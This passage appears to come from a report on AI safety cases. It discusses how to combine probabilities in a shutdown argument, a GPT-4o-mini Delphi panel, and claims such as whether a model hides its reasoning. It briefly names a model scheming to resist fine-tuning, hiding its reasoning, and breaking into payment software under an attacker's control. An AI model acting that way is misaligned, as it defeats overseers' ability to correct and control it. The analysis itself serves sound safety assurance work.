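Barrett and colleagues apply this to a small piece of the cyberattack argument by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detecting the attack would take one day, revising the safety case five, and shutting the model down one. The claim has seven components: evidence for each of the three steps, a reason to think the evidence for each step is relevant, and a premise that the steps follow one another without delay.

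They combine the components in two ways. The product rule multiplies the seven probabilities. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1, which is B1 for seven parts. Their made-up probabilities range from 60% to 90%. The product is about 17%, while the doubts add up to 150%, so the second rule guarantees nothing. To reach 95% overall, every component would need about 99.3% by either rule:

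$$1-7(1-p)=0.95 \Rightarrow p\approx 0.9929, \qquad p^7=0.95 \Rightarrow p\approx 0.9927.$$

Only the product rule requires the doubts to be independent, contrary to what the paper says. The sum of doubts rule gives a valid lower bound on confidence however the doubts are related. When every component is highly credible, the two rules give nearly the same result, so a developer can use the sum without having to show that the doubts are independent.

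Hardly anyone could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day, and this is only a fragment of the whole case. The arithmetic also gives a thorough case a lower score than a careless one that leaves its assumptions unstated, because each claim a developer writes down adds a little doubt. This would particularly affect modular cases, since the purpose of contracts is to make assumptions explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

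To make the basic probabilities more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts about the cyberattack argument. The panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely to be justified, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist fine-tuning, at 19%. Repeating the procedure gave similar answers.

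I would put little weight on that consistency. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people would be.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. In the seven-day example, settling the doubt about whether monitoring would detect attacks raises the product from 17% to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure raises it only to 20%. Other things being equal, the developer should probably work on detection first, and that ranking may hold even if all the probabilities are somewhat off. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend using such figures for comparisons and attach little significance to their absolute size.

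In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in safety cases, and only one had a positive view.

### Claims better left without a number

The retailer can put figures on some of its claims by testing the refund limits, counting late responses in drills, and estimating how often the agent makes a wrong payment. For others, such as the claim that the model does not hide its reasoning, any probability would be a guess. If the provider assigned that claim a probability of 95% and multiplied it with the measured figures, readers would find it hard to tell the guess from the measurements, and the final result would look more reliable than it is.

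Engineers of critical systems already mix the two kinds of claim. A safety requirement for an aircraft might state that a failure should not occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which implies a very low rate. Bloomfield and Rushby explain another rule, that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Engineers can check this by studying the design, without estimating how likely each fault is. The retailer could adopt a similar rule that no single fault, including a model under an attacker's complete control, may both defeat the refund limits and refill the refund account. The design in the calculation above would break this rule whatever the probability of a break-in, because one break-in did both.

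Even guessed probabilities can be useful because they expose disagreements. Two reviewers can both call a claim "likely" while one means 60% and the other 95%. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce but thought the effort improved the safety case. They suggest showing decision-makers the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of expert agreement alongside the numerical confidence, rather than trying to convey all of this in a single percentage.

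The firms can get some of the benefit of numbers without inventing them. Suppose they will accept at most a 5% chance that the money claim is false over a year, and the doubts they can measure add up to 3%. The remaining claims may then contribute no more than 2% in total. Reviewers only need to decide whether they would defend a figure below 2% for the chance that the model breaks into the payment software, not estimate it exactly. If they wouldn't, the retailer should change the system so that a break-in does less damage, for example by moving the limits onto the bank's computers.
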